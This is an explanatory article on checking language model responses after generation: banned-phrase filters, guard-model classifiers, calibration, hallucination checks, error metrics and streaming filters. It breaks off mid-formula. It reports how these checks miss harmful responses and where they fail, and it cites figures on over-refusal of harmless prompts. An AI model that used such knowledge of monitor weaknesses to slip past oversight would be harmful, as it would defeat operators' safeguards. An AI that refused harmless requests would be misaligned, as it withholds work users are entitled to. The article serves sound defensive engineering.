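# Checking Language Model Responses After Generation: Safety Filters, Re-ranking, Confidence Scores and Hallucination Checks

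## What happens to a response after the model has written it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer one to the public, as a chatbot or as part of another product, usually pass its responses through other programs, which can deliver a response unchanged, alter it, replace it or withhold it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, name the common kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's text and, where a model can run code or operate tools, a monitor that can stop an action. An output filter is any check that can block, cut off or replace a response because of its content. Other checks look for mistakes by estimating how likely a response is to be wrong or by comparing its statements with a document.

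### Tokens and chance

Models handle text as tokens, pieces that may be a whole word or part of one. The word "uncertainty", in an example from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), might split into "un", "certain" and "ty". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, write it, is the product of all these steps:

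P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Programmers usually work with the logarithm of each probability, the "logprob", which turns the product of the probabilities into a sum. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative logprobs.

Each token is usually picked at random, weighted by the probabilities, so an unlikely one is sometimes chosen. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting model output, shows a Gemini response containing a token that the model had given a probability of only 11.76% (a logprob of about −2.14). Even small chances of picking a different token add up over a long response. If a model gave 99% to every token of a 200-token response, the probability of that exact response would be only about 13%. The same prompt can therefore produce a sound response once and a bad one the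 next time.

### Why check the output at all

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and to get facts right. This training helps a great deal, but *PLLuM* (2025), the technical report on a family of Polish language models, shows that some unsafe responses remain. The PLLuM team ran 18,656 harmful prompts, built with ten attack techniques, through several versions of their models. Versions trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety produced unsafe text for 70% to 79% of the prompts. After safety training the figure was about 1%, or some 140 to 190 unsafe responses per model. The safer versions also refused between 3% and 9% of harmless prompts, while the earlier ones had refused about 1% or fewer. These are fairly small models from 2025, and the exact rates will differ elsewhere. A separate check on the responses lets the operator make adjustments without retraining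 the model. The PLLuM team, for example, can add a filter for a new kind of risk while the service keeps running.

Training does not fully solve the problem of inaccuracy either. Li and colleagues point out that models trained to predict the next token are prone to false statements, and that without further assumptions nobody can guarantee in general that a model will avoid them.

Many operators screen the user's prompt instead. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, describes how input and output checks differ. A check on the input can stop a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to make the model produce what its developer meant to prevent) before the operator has paid to run the model. A check on the output can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Random sampling alone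 makes such cases possible, because the same prompt can produce different responses. An output check can also look for faults that appear only in the response, such as a leaked phone number or a wrong date.

Output checks also work when the input check has failed. In the system that *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes, the output check is the last safeguard before the user, and it can block a bad response even after an attack has influenced the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, also supports checking the output, since a harmful output is what the attack aims to produce. The drawback is that output checks can delay the response. Artificial Analysis notes that a prompt check can often run alongside the model, while an output check may force the operator to hold text back until the check finishes.

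### From the model to the screen

Suppose a hotel chain runs an AI assistant, and a guest asks how late she can cancel. The software gives the model the chain's booking policy, which allows free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival. The model writes that she can cancel for free until 24 hours before arrival, and adds the name and mobile number of an employee mentioned in the document.

Simple rules take the least computation to run on this response. Format validation, for example, takes the text and a specification and returns pass or fail. If the hotel's website requires a data record with one field for the answer and another for the source, a short program can test whether the response fits. Guardrails AI, an open-source package, combines instructions in the prompt with validation after generation. It appears in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening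 on openness and AI safety.

Pattern matching finds text in a given format, such as a telephone number or an email address, and returns its position so that the software can mask it. The patterns are usually written as regular expressions, a compact notation for describing text formats. Cloudera's product manual *Content filters in Guardrails* describes filters that combine regular expressions with Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data. These filters don't call a language model, and they always give the same result for the same text.

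However, a pattern for nine-digit identity numbers will also match a nine-digit order number. *SurrogateShield* (2026) adds a checksum, an arithmetic test that the digits of a genuine number must pass. A random nine-digit string passes about one time in ten, so the test cuts false alarms roughly tenfold. *SurrogateShield* screens queries before they leave the user's machine, but the same technique can be applied to responses. It would find the employee's mobile number. Her name is harder to find because names have no fixed format. For names, *SurrogateShield* uses a statistical recogniser instead of an exact rule, with a default confidence of 0.88 for people and 0.74 for places.

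Only some rules can be enforced perfectly. Amer and colleagues call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model able to produce any string of characters, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. One half of the proof is short, because an exact filter would itself be such an algorithm. A rule that bans a list of phrasings meets this condition. Rules about whether a statement is true, or about what a program will do when run, in general do not. Every filter for a rule that fails the condition misjudges infinitely many texts.

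The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because it sets no minimum on the average error rate and doesn't apply to texts of limited length, which are the only kind anyone receives. An exact filter for such texts might, however, be an impossibly long lookup table. The theorem is still a good reason to write a rule about truth or effect as a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use. Even a rule that can be enforced perfectly may be a bad one, since an exact ban on a slur also blocks a history lesson that quotes it.

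Checks that have to interpret the text run after the rules. A harm classifier takes the response, often together with the prompt, and returns a label or a score. It may be a small program trained for the purpose or a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. The hotel response would pass because it contains nothing harmful.

Some systems generate several candidate responses, rate each with a scorer, and keep the one rated highest. Another candidate might have given the guest the right deadline. A confidence check estimates how likely the response is to be correct, and calibration is how well such estimates match how often responses are actually correct. A claim checker splits the response into statements, compares each with the policy document, and reports which ones have support. This check is the most likely to catch "24 hours", because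 the sentence is polite, well formed and harmless, and the error shows only when the sentence is compared with the document.

Products combine these checks in different ways. The PLLuM team's filter, Guard, sits between the user and the model and checks text going in both directions. It first replaces personal data with placeholders. Then it runs a keyword and pattern filter and three trained classifiers, for harmful, erotic and aggressive text. If a finished response fails, Guard sends the model an internal prompt to revise it and checks the new version before delivering it. The operator can instead have Guard return a fixed text. When Guard delivers a response sentence by sentence, it can only stop and show a refusal if a sentence fails, because the user may have already read the earlier ones.

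### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers would call the hotel assistant's "24 hours" a hallucination, a word they use for two different faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Later, as people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word spread to fluent statements that are false about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls a lack of support in the source a faithfulness hallucination and a false statement about the world a factuality hallucination. Plainer names are *unsupported claim* and *factual error*.

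A factual error and a contradiction of the source can each occur without the other. If the hotel changed its policy last week and nobody updated the document, an answer that follows the document is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues give the reverse case, in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked for his address, the model answers that he is fictional and has none. The answer is true but contradicts the passage.

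The proposed remedy is for every evaluation to name its reference (a document, a database, the real world) and say which source wins in a conflict. A hallucination is then any claim that is false by that reference. This definition doesn't cover every use of the word. A claim that the reference neither confirms nor refutes is "unknown" under the proposal, but summarisation researchers would count it as a hallucination. Two detectors can therefore disagree about the same sentence even when both work correctly, and a reported 40% cut in hallucinations means little unless we know which kind was counted.

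### What a check can read

Checks also differ in how much they can see of the model that wrote the response. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels.

With *text only*, a check can classify the words, ask the model how confident it is, or request more responses to the same prompt and see whether they agree. Anyone who can use the model can do this. With *token probabilities*, a check can also measure how likely each token was when the model chose it, and so find places where the model had several plausible alternatives. With *internal activations*, the numbers the model computes while producing each token, a developer can train an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input instead of the text.

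Companies that run their own models have all three levels of access, but their customers usually have less. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes the middle level, where a customer gets the logprob of each token in the response and those of a few likely alternatives at each position. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) documents how this access has been shrinking, covering models released up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 alternatives per position. GPT-5 returned no logprobs, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five alternatives, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini offered logprobs at version 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic's Claude has never provided them. A business that builds on one of these models may therefore be unable to use methods that depend on token probabilities.

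The restriction applies to the model that wrote the response. An operator who runs an open guard model as a separate program can read all of the guard model's probabilities.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter checks 100,000 responses, of which 100 are bad, and flags 90 of the bad ones. Its *recall*, the share of bad responses that it flags, is 90%. If its *false positive rate*, the share of good responses that it flags, is only 1%, it still raises 999 false alarms, because there are 99,900 good responses. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, so its *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are bad, is about 8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through the same calculation for a hypothetical defence against deepfake fraud, and the arithmetic is the same for any rare fault.

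Now cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and leave the recall alone.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Good responses flagged | 999 of 99,900 | about 100 of 99,900 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| F1 | 15% | 62% |

The second filter catches no more bad responses than the first, but it wrongly flags fewer acceptable ones. *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are reasonably high. Accuracy would be useless here because a filter that never flags anything correctly classifies 99.9% of these responses, while the first filter in the table correctly classifies only 99.0%.

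*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general formula. With R for recall, FPR for the false positive rate and r for the base rate (the share of all cases that are bad):

precision = (R × r) / (R × r + FPR × (1 − r))

The base rate is easy to forget because test sets often contain about as many bad cases as good ones. On a roughly balanced test set, the PLLuM team's classifier for harmful text had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 93.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 9%. If only one text in 1,000 were harmful, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 1%. Precision could be higher in practice, because the harmless text in real traffic may well be easier to classify than that in the test set, but 91% is not a realistic expectation.

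Most checks compute a score and act when it passes a *threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more bad responses through. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses as its score the probability that a classifier gives to the token "Unsafe". On average over nine test sets, one classifier that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones at the default threshold of 0.5. When the researchers raised the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts. Without the reasoning step, it caught 40.0% at the same false alarm rate.

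*AUROC* measures how well a score separates bad responses from good ones, independent of any threshold. It is the probability that a random bad response scores higher than a random good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A filter built on a score with a high AUROC can still perform poorly. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study, used synthetic examples to test a commercial service that screens user messages. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUROC of 100%, but the service still missed 14.4% of the harmful messages because its rule for recommending action did not fall where the score separated them from the harmless ones.

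AUROC also doesn't change with the base rate. In the example from Ho and colleagues, the first filter's precision falls from 47.6% when one case in 100 is bad to 0.9% when one in 10,000 is, but its AUROC stays the same.

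## Classifiers that judge whether a finished response is harmful

### From toxicity scores to guard models

The first widely used classifiers for this job were built to moderate online comments. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a piece of text is. The labelling instructions quoted in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* define toxicity by whether a comment is likely to "make you leave a discussion". Jigsaw also ran three public competitions to build better classifiers. The first used separate labels for threats, insults, obscenity and identity hate, among others. The moderation company Unitary then trained models on the data from all three competitions and released them as Detoxify, a free Python library introduced in Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*.

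Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, and its operators offer no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Detoxify is still available, but its latest release was in February 2024 (Unitary, *detoxify 0.5.2*, 2024).

Toxicity scores were always a poor fit for chatbots because they rate how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, which a calm, well-organised recipe for a nerve agent would not do. *AprielGuard* (2025), a technical report on a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, adds that older moderation services typically cannot distinguish risks that come from the user from those that come from the model, and that their policies are hard to adapt.

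Meta's Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern for later classifiers. A language model receives a list of risk categories along with the conversation and generates its verdict as text (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, *GLiGuard*, 2026). WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (the "strict" setting) or as safe ("loose"). Its Qwen3Guard-Gen version classifies complete text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores text as the model writes it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy and applies one that the operator writes.

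GLiGuard returns to a smaller design, with 0.3 billion parameters against 7 to 27 billion for the guards its developers compared it with. It takes the names of all the labels together with the text and scores every label at once, without generating words. The developers report up to 17 times lower latency than the larger guards and the second-best average F1 on responses.

### One classification, step by step

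One of NVIDIA's guard models uses a prompt template that Artificial Analysis reproduced in full. The template opens with an instruction to check a conversation against a safety policy, followed by 23 numbered categories, from "Violence" to "Immoral/Unethical". It then gives the user's message, the model's response and the required output format, which consists of a safe or unsafe rating for the message, another for the response, and the categories violated.

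The guard then does what any language model does and computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The operator could simply take the word that the guard writes. To get an adjustable score instead, the operator reads the logits z of the two label tokens and ignores all the others. The formula, from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, is:

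P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If a classifier gives "unsafe" a logit of 2.0 and "safe" a logit of 0.5, the probability of "unsafe" is 82%. A filter blocks this response if its threshold is 50% and delivers it if its threshold is 90%.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), an Alibaba report on another guard model, describes a finer version. The first token this guard generates stands for a category, and the built-in policy has 28 categories of risk. The operator can set a different threshold for each, for example to be strict about weapons and relaxed about swearing. In its own tests, the team used a threshold of 0.5 for all prompts and 0.8 for all responses.

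The decision rule can miss harmful responses, though, because it compares only the top category's probability with the threshold. Suppose a response gets 45% for dangerous weapons, 40% for terrorism and 15% for safe. The harmful categories total 85%, but neither reaches the 80% threshold, so the rule passes the response. An operator can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of the harmful categories and comparing the total with the threshold.

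### Why a refusal and an answer need opposite labels

Suppose a user in distress asks for methods of suicide. One response declines and gives the number of a crisis line, and another lists methods. An output filter must deliver the first response and block the second. A filter that reacts mainly to the prompt would block both, and the user would not see the crisis line number.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, studied this problem in models that take images as well as text. They sort responses to harmful prompts into refusals, warnings (which may cite the law or try to dissuade the user) and harmful answers, and only the harmful answers need blocking. A guard that checks only the prompt can't tell which kind of response the model will give, so it has to treat them all as harmful. Li and Zhan found that several such guards substantially increased refusals of benign requests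 that looked risky.

Developers use training data to teach guards to judge a response separately from its prompt. The YuFeng team had a range of models, including some with their safety training removed, write both safe and unsafe responses to the same kinds of prompt. They split each explanation of a label into one about the prompt and one about the response. They also had models rewrite evasive replies as helpful, harmless answers, so that the guard would learn to accept such answers.

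A guard can also detect refusals separately. One of GLiGuard's decision rules marks a response as safe whenever the guard detects a refusal. This is risky because a response can open with an apology and then give the harmful instructions anyway. For their published scores, Zaratiana and colleagues instead used the rule with the best average F1, which combines the safety verdict with the harm categories.

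The YuFeng team tested guards on SEval2.0, a dataset designed to check whether a guard passes constructive responses, and found large differences. On responses, F1 was 81% for YuFeng-XGuard, 76% for gpt-oss-safeguard (the 20-billion-parameter version), 66% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on its strict setting, 41% for Llama Guard 3 and 26% for WildGuard. YuFeng-XGuard had an advantage because it takes its categories from the same family of benchmarks, but that doesn't explain the wide spread among the other guards.

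### Built-in categories or a written policy

A guard with fixed categories learns the boundaries of each category during training. In its default mode, YuFeng-XGuard receives only the category names as input and applies the standards it learned in training. The team's report describes each category in a sentence, but an operator can't move a boundary by editing that description.

When an operator supplies the policy at run time, its text defines what counts as a violation. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard is about a page long. It distinguishes requests for harmful content, harmful depictions, and benign mentions of a sensitive topic, then lists nine kinds of violation and gives six worked examples. It prohibits questions about building a pipe bomb but not questions about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. The policy covers only the user's message, so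 an operator who wants to check responses would have to write a different one.

A guard has to be good at following such policies, and the YuFeng team trained for this with counterfactuals. A larger model takes a labelled text and writes a rule that either keeps the label or reverses it, for instance by banning something harmless. The guard then has to label the text by that rule, even when this contradicts what it learned about the text before.

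The results depend on how the policy changes. In one of the team's tests, an online shop adds a new prohibition, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. YuFeng-XGuard caught 84% of violations and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 64%, both with 99% precision. In the other test, the operator widens or narrows an existing category. Both guards caught about 90% or more of violations, but precision was only 65% for YuFeng-XGuard and 52% for gpt-oss-safeguard, so between a third and a half of what they flagged was allowed under the revised policy. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, had a higher F1 than either guard in both tests when it reasoned before answering, but it is larger than both and the reasoning adds computation.

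### Reasoning before the label

Many newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. To measure the effect, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data twice, once with reasoning and once with labels only. On standard tests of response classification, reasoning raised average F1 from 83.1% to 83.6%. On tests with custom policies, the gain was larger, from 84.5% to 87.8%. Some of these policies contradict the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work.

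The baseline guard, which did not reason, took 0.019 seconds per text. Full reasoning increased that time by 171%, while reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 35%. The one-sentence version kept its score on the standard tests but lost most of the gain on custom policies.

Some of the benefit may come from training on reasoning rather than from writing it out for each text. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another guard on examples, half of which included reasoning. It scored 84.4% on responses when run without reasoning, higher than the guard trained without reasoning.

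In a second controlled comparison, *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took guards of three sizes that already reasoned in writing and trained them further, either with reasoning or with labels only. When judging responses, the reasoning version did about one point better than the labels-only version at 8 billion parameters, but 0.7 points worse at 3 billion and 0.9 points worse at 1 billion. AprielGuard's F1 on safety risks was 88% without reasoning and 87% with it. Chegini and colleagues, as the previous section described, found that reasoning greatly reduced recall when they allowed only 1% false alarms. An operator with an ordinary policy therefore has little reason to use written reasoning, though there is a stronger case for it when the policy is unusual.

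Liu, Li and colleagues designed RealGuard to get the benefit of reasoning before a verdict without the delay of writing it out. The guard feeds the model's internal state back in as the next input, instead of writing text, up to six times. It stops early if the model assigns a high enough probability to ending the process. The 8-billion-parameter version took 57 milliseconds per text, compared with 792 for the guard it started from, and its F1 on responses was slightly higher (81.6% against 81.0%).

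Written reasons also help people who review decisions, but a guard can supply them after its label. YuFeng-XGuard gives its label first, which took 34 milliseconds in the RealGuard tests, and can then write an explanation in another 1.2 seconds. Such explanations can be misleading. In one of the RealGuard examples, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal and the assistant answers that it is not. Digoxin is a heart drug, and an overdose can kill. RealGuard labelled the response harmless, and the explanation approvingly described it as providing factual information.

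### How guards score on harmful responses

The RealGuard comparison tested 16 guard models, some in two settings, on five sets of responses. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain questions and answers collected for safety research. The HarmBench set comes from a benchmark of attacks on models, and WildGuardTest mixes direct and adversarial requests. XSTest contrasts safe prompts that include alarming words with unsafe prompts. The table gives F1 in percent for some of the guards. The last column weights each dataset by its number of examples.

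| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 81.9 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.8 | 44.9 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| WildGuard | 86.0 | 64.1 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (loose) | 86.7 | 63.4 | 85.4 | 93.7 | 79.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.1 | 70.9 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
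| RealGuard-8B | 85.7 | 72.5 | 87.4 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 81.6 |
| CoLaGuard-8B | 86.2 | 71.2 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 80.8 | 81.7 |

The top three are too close together to rank, since RealGuard's score varied by about 0.3 points between training runs. The two Llama Guards score clearly lower, mostly because they miss more harmful responses. Across all five sets, Llama Guard 4 caught 53% of harmful responses, while Qwen3Guard on its strict setting caught 83%.

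These figures don't include gpt-oss-safeguard. In the YuFeng team's comparison, it averaged 81.8% across seven sets of responses, close to strict Qwen3Guard at 83.6% and well above WildGuard at 76.6%.

A guard with a higher F1 can still be worse for some operators. The AprielGuard paper also reports false positive rates, measured on a collection that is about four-fifths conversations and one-fifth single prompts. Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 5%, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode had 94% and 18%. At these rates, in the earlier example of 100,000 responses with 100 bad ones, Llama Guard 3 would catch 68 of the bad responses and wrongly flag about 5,000 good ones. Qwen3Guard would catch 94 and wrongly flag about 18,000. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than these test sets, but few consumer products could accept a false positive rate anywhere near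 18%.

It is unclear how much of the variation between datasets comes from disagreement about labels, and the SafeRLHF scores are the most suspicious. Llama Guard 3 scores 44.9% on SafeRLHF in this table, but 88.9% in the YuFeng comparison and 89% in AprielGuard's. Differences in how the teams ran the guard are very unlikely to explain this gap, because the same three comparisons give it similar scores on BeaverTails (67.7%, 67.7% and 69%). More likely, the teams used different versions of SafeRLHF. The RealGuard and YuFeng reports cite different papers for the dataset, and RealGuard's set has 2,000 examples while AprielGuard's has more than 16,000.

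Results from Qwen3Guard, which has a middle label called "controversial", support this explanation. Counting controversial responses as unsafe instead of safe raises its F1 by 7 points on RealGuard's version of SafeRLHF but lowers it by 3 points on the YuFeng version. The guard assigns the same labels either way, so the line between safe and unsafe seems to differ between the two versions.

SafeRLHF explains only part of the gap between the guards. Leaving it out of the weighted averages raises Llama Guard 4 to 71.6% and strict Qwen3Guard to 84.9%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 13.

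Disagreement affects the other datasets as well. When the YuFeng team relabelled its training data under a single policy, some labels flipped between safe and unsafe, and the team dropped inconsistent examples, about 10% of the data. A guard that applied one policy perfectly would therefore lose points on a test built for another. Training on examples from the same dataset as the test also helps, because the guard sees how its annotators judge harm. RealGuard, which scored well on BeaverTails, had learned from the training portions of BeaverTails and WildGuard's dataset. Nobody has separated these effects from real differences in skill. A gap of two or three points between guards trained on different data probably means very little, while a gap of 13 points is hard to explain by labels alone.

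The 2026 Artificial Analysis comparison is of little help with output filtering because it tested each guard only on user prompts, 7,232 of them, and performance on prompts is a poor guide to performance on responses. In the RealGuard tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did 7 points better on prompts with the loose setting but 2 points better on responses with the strict one, so an operator who relied on prompt scores would choose the wrong setting for an output filter. A more extreme case is PolyGuard, a multilingual guard in the YuFeng comparison, which scored 92.2% on the prompts in XSTest and 35.2% on the responses.

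### Good responses that guards block

An average false positive rate doesn't show whose text a filter wrongly blocks. A known problem with toxicity scorers is that they can learn to treat words for religious, ethnic or sexual minorities as a sign of abuse, because those words appear often in abusive comments. They can then give high scores to comments by people merely describing their own lives. Jigsaw devoted its second competition to this problem. Unitary explains that the organisers labelled the identities mentioned in comments and added a metric for bias.

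Dialect creates a similar risk, since an annotator from outside a community may mistake its ordinary speech for an insult, and the classifier then learns that mistake. The RealGuard comparison doesn't show whether guard models have inherited these faults, because it doesn't break down its results by identity group or dialect, and a model can have a good overall F1 and still have a high error rate for a small group.

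Guards do better with generally alarming words. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts built around such words, and most guards in the table score above 90% on the responses. But XSTest dates from 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train for questions of this style.

Professional language makes guards both miss harmful text and flag harmless text. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law, annotated by experts in those fields. In one prompt, the user asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about risk, but a general guard may miss the harm. At classifying responses, WildGuard did up to 15.3% worse than the specialised guard the team trained.

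That result mainly concerns harm that guards miss, but a guard's policy can also cause it to block acceptable responses. YuFeng-XGuard's default categories include medical diagnoses and treatment plans from someone without professional qualifications, and unqualified interpretations of the law. These rules are sensible for a general chatbot, but in a hospital or law firm they could block the responses that the assistant is there to provide. The operator would have to narrow the categories, and guards handled that kind of change with low precision in the YuFeng-XGuard paper's test.

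Experts can also disagree about what is harmful. Choi and colleagues label a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, while noting that the practice isn't always illegal. Arbitrage betting means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers so that the odds guarantee a profit. A guard that allowed the answer would be scored as wrong on this test, although many operators would allow it too.

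Classifiers make more errors in languages other than English. YuFeng-XGuard did worse in early tests on several language families, including Slavic and Austronesian, so its developers added training data in 25 languages. On responses in the multilingual PolyGuard benchmark, F1 ranged from 41% for Google's ShieldGemma to 79% for YuFeng-XGuard, with Llama Guard 4 at 55%. F1 alone doesn't show whether speakers of these languages get more harmful responses or more wrongful blocks. When AprielGuard's developers translated their English tests into eight languages, its performance dropped only in Japanese, and only slightly. But machine-translated text contains little of the slang and mixing of languages that real users produce, so the test was probably too easy.

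### How far to trust a guard's confidence

A threshold of 90% suggests that the filter acts only when it is nine-tenths sure. This is true only if the guard is well calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

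If a guard gives 100 verdicts, all with 95% confidence, and 75 are right, the error is 20 percentage points.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards, all now old. When the guards judged responses, their average calibration error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one built on Llama 2. It was 18.8% for WildGuard and 24.0% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. The main fault was overconfidence. On WildGuard's set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, including many that were wrong.

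Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. If an operator replaces the main model but keeps the same guard, the old threshold may no longer correspond to the same probability of harm.

The study tested repairs that need no retraining. The more useful one for responses was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on labelled examples. For example, if the guard's logits are 6 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", its probability for "unsafe" is 99.8%, and dividing both logits by 3 lowers it to 88%.

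Newer evidence is patchier but suggests that the problem persists. Zaratiana and colleagues saw overconfident predictions in their early experiments with GLiGuard in 2026 and changed the training to discourage them. Chegini and colleagues' reasoning classifier had low recall at a 1% false alarm rate because one safe text in a hundred scored higher than about 86% of the unsafe ones. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it changes the scores but not their order.

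## Filters that can stop a response while it is being written

Chatbots usually display a response as the model writes it, because a long one can take many seconds to finish. Most guard models judge the finished text, so the operator must either delay the response until it has been checked or show it unchecked. A streaming filter scores the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

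### Holding text back or showing it at once

By default, OpenAI's Guardrails software waits for every check to finish before showing the user anything, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. A faster setting shows text immediately and runs the output checks at the same time, so prohibited content may appear briefly before a check detects it. OpenAI recommends the faster setting for low-risk uses where speed matters.

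Checking the response in chunks is a compromise between the two. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects tokens in a hidden buffer until they form a sentence or part of one. A guard then checks everything written so far while the model writes the next chunk. The user sees each chunk only after it has passed.

The SentGuard paper estimated the delays by replaying test responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. One check took 36 milliseconds. The table applies these figures to a model that writes 40 tokens a second.

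| Method | Wait for the first words | Delay added by the end | Unchecked text shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at once, check at the end | 0.03 s | none | all of it |
| Hold everything, check at the end | 4.04 s | 36 ms | none |
| Check each chunk while the model pauses | 0.29 s | 576 ms | none |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.29 s | 36 ms | none |

The last method works well as long as the model takes longer to write a chunk than the guard takes to check one. At 160 tokens a second, ten tokens take 62.5 milliseconds, so the guard still keeps up. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind on each chunk, and the total delay grows to about 103 milliseconds.

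Stopping early also saves the computation needed to write the rest. On the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped the model after less than 5% of the tokens on average, which saved about 450 tokens per response.

### Why half a response is hard to judge

A chunk can pass a check and still be harmful, because the guard has to decide from a prefix, the part of the response written so far. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the response here will interrupt chemistry lessons, but waiting may let part of the procedure through.

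Every extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm, since a single flag ends the response. If each check of a harmless response had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 16 checks would stop about 15% of harmless responses, and 160 checks would stop about 80%. Real errors are not independent, because each prefix is nearly the same as the next, so the rate grows more slowly, but it can still get very high. Yu and colleagues ran several ordinary guards on successive prefixes from StreamSafe, their own test set, where the responses include the model's reasoning. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92% on the complete responses, but it flagged 59% of the safe ones on at least one prefix.

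In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter classifier they had trained on complete responses. When they gave it complete responses, it flagged 92% of the harmful ones and 7% of the harmless ones. When they applied it to the text as it grew, it flagged 98% of the harmful responses and 37% of the harmless ones.

The obvious remedy is to train the filter on prefixes, but then every prefix needs a label. The easiest method is to give each token the label of the whole response. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that this marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

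Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain what such labels do to a filter. Suppose two training responses share a harmless opening, and then one turns harmful and the other does not. The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the filter's estimated probability of harm. On the shared opening, the average loss is

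−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

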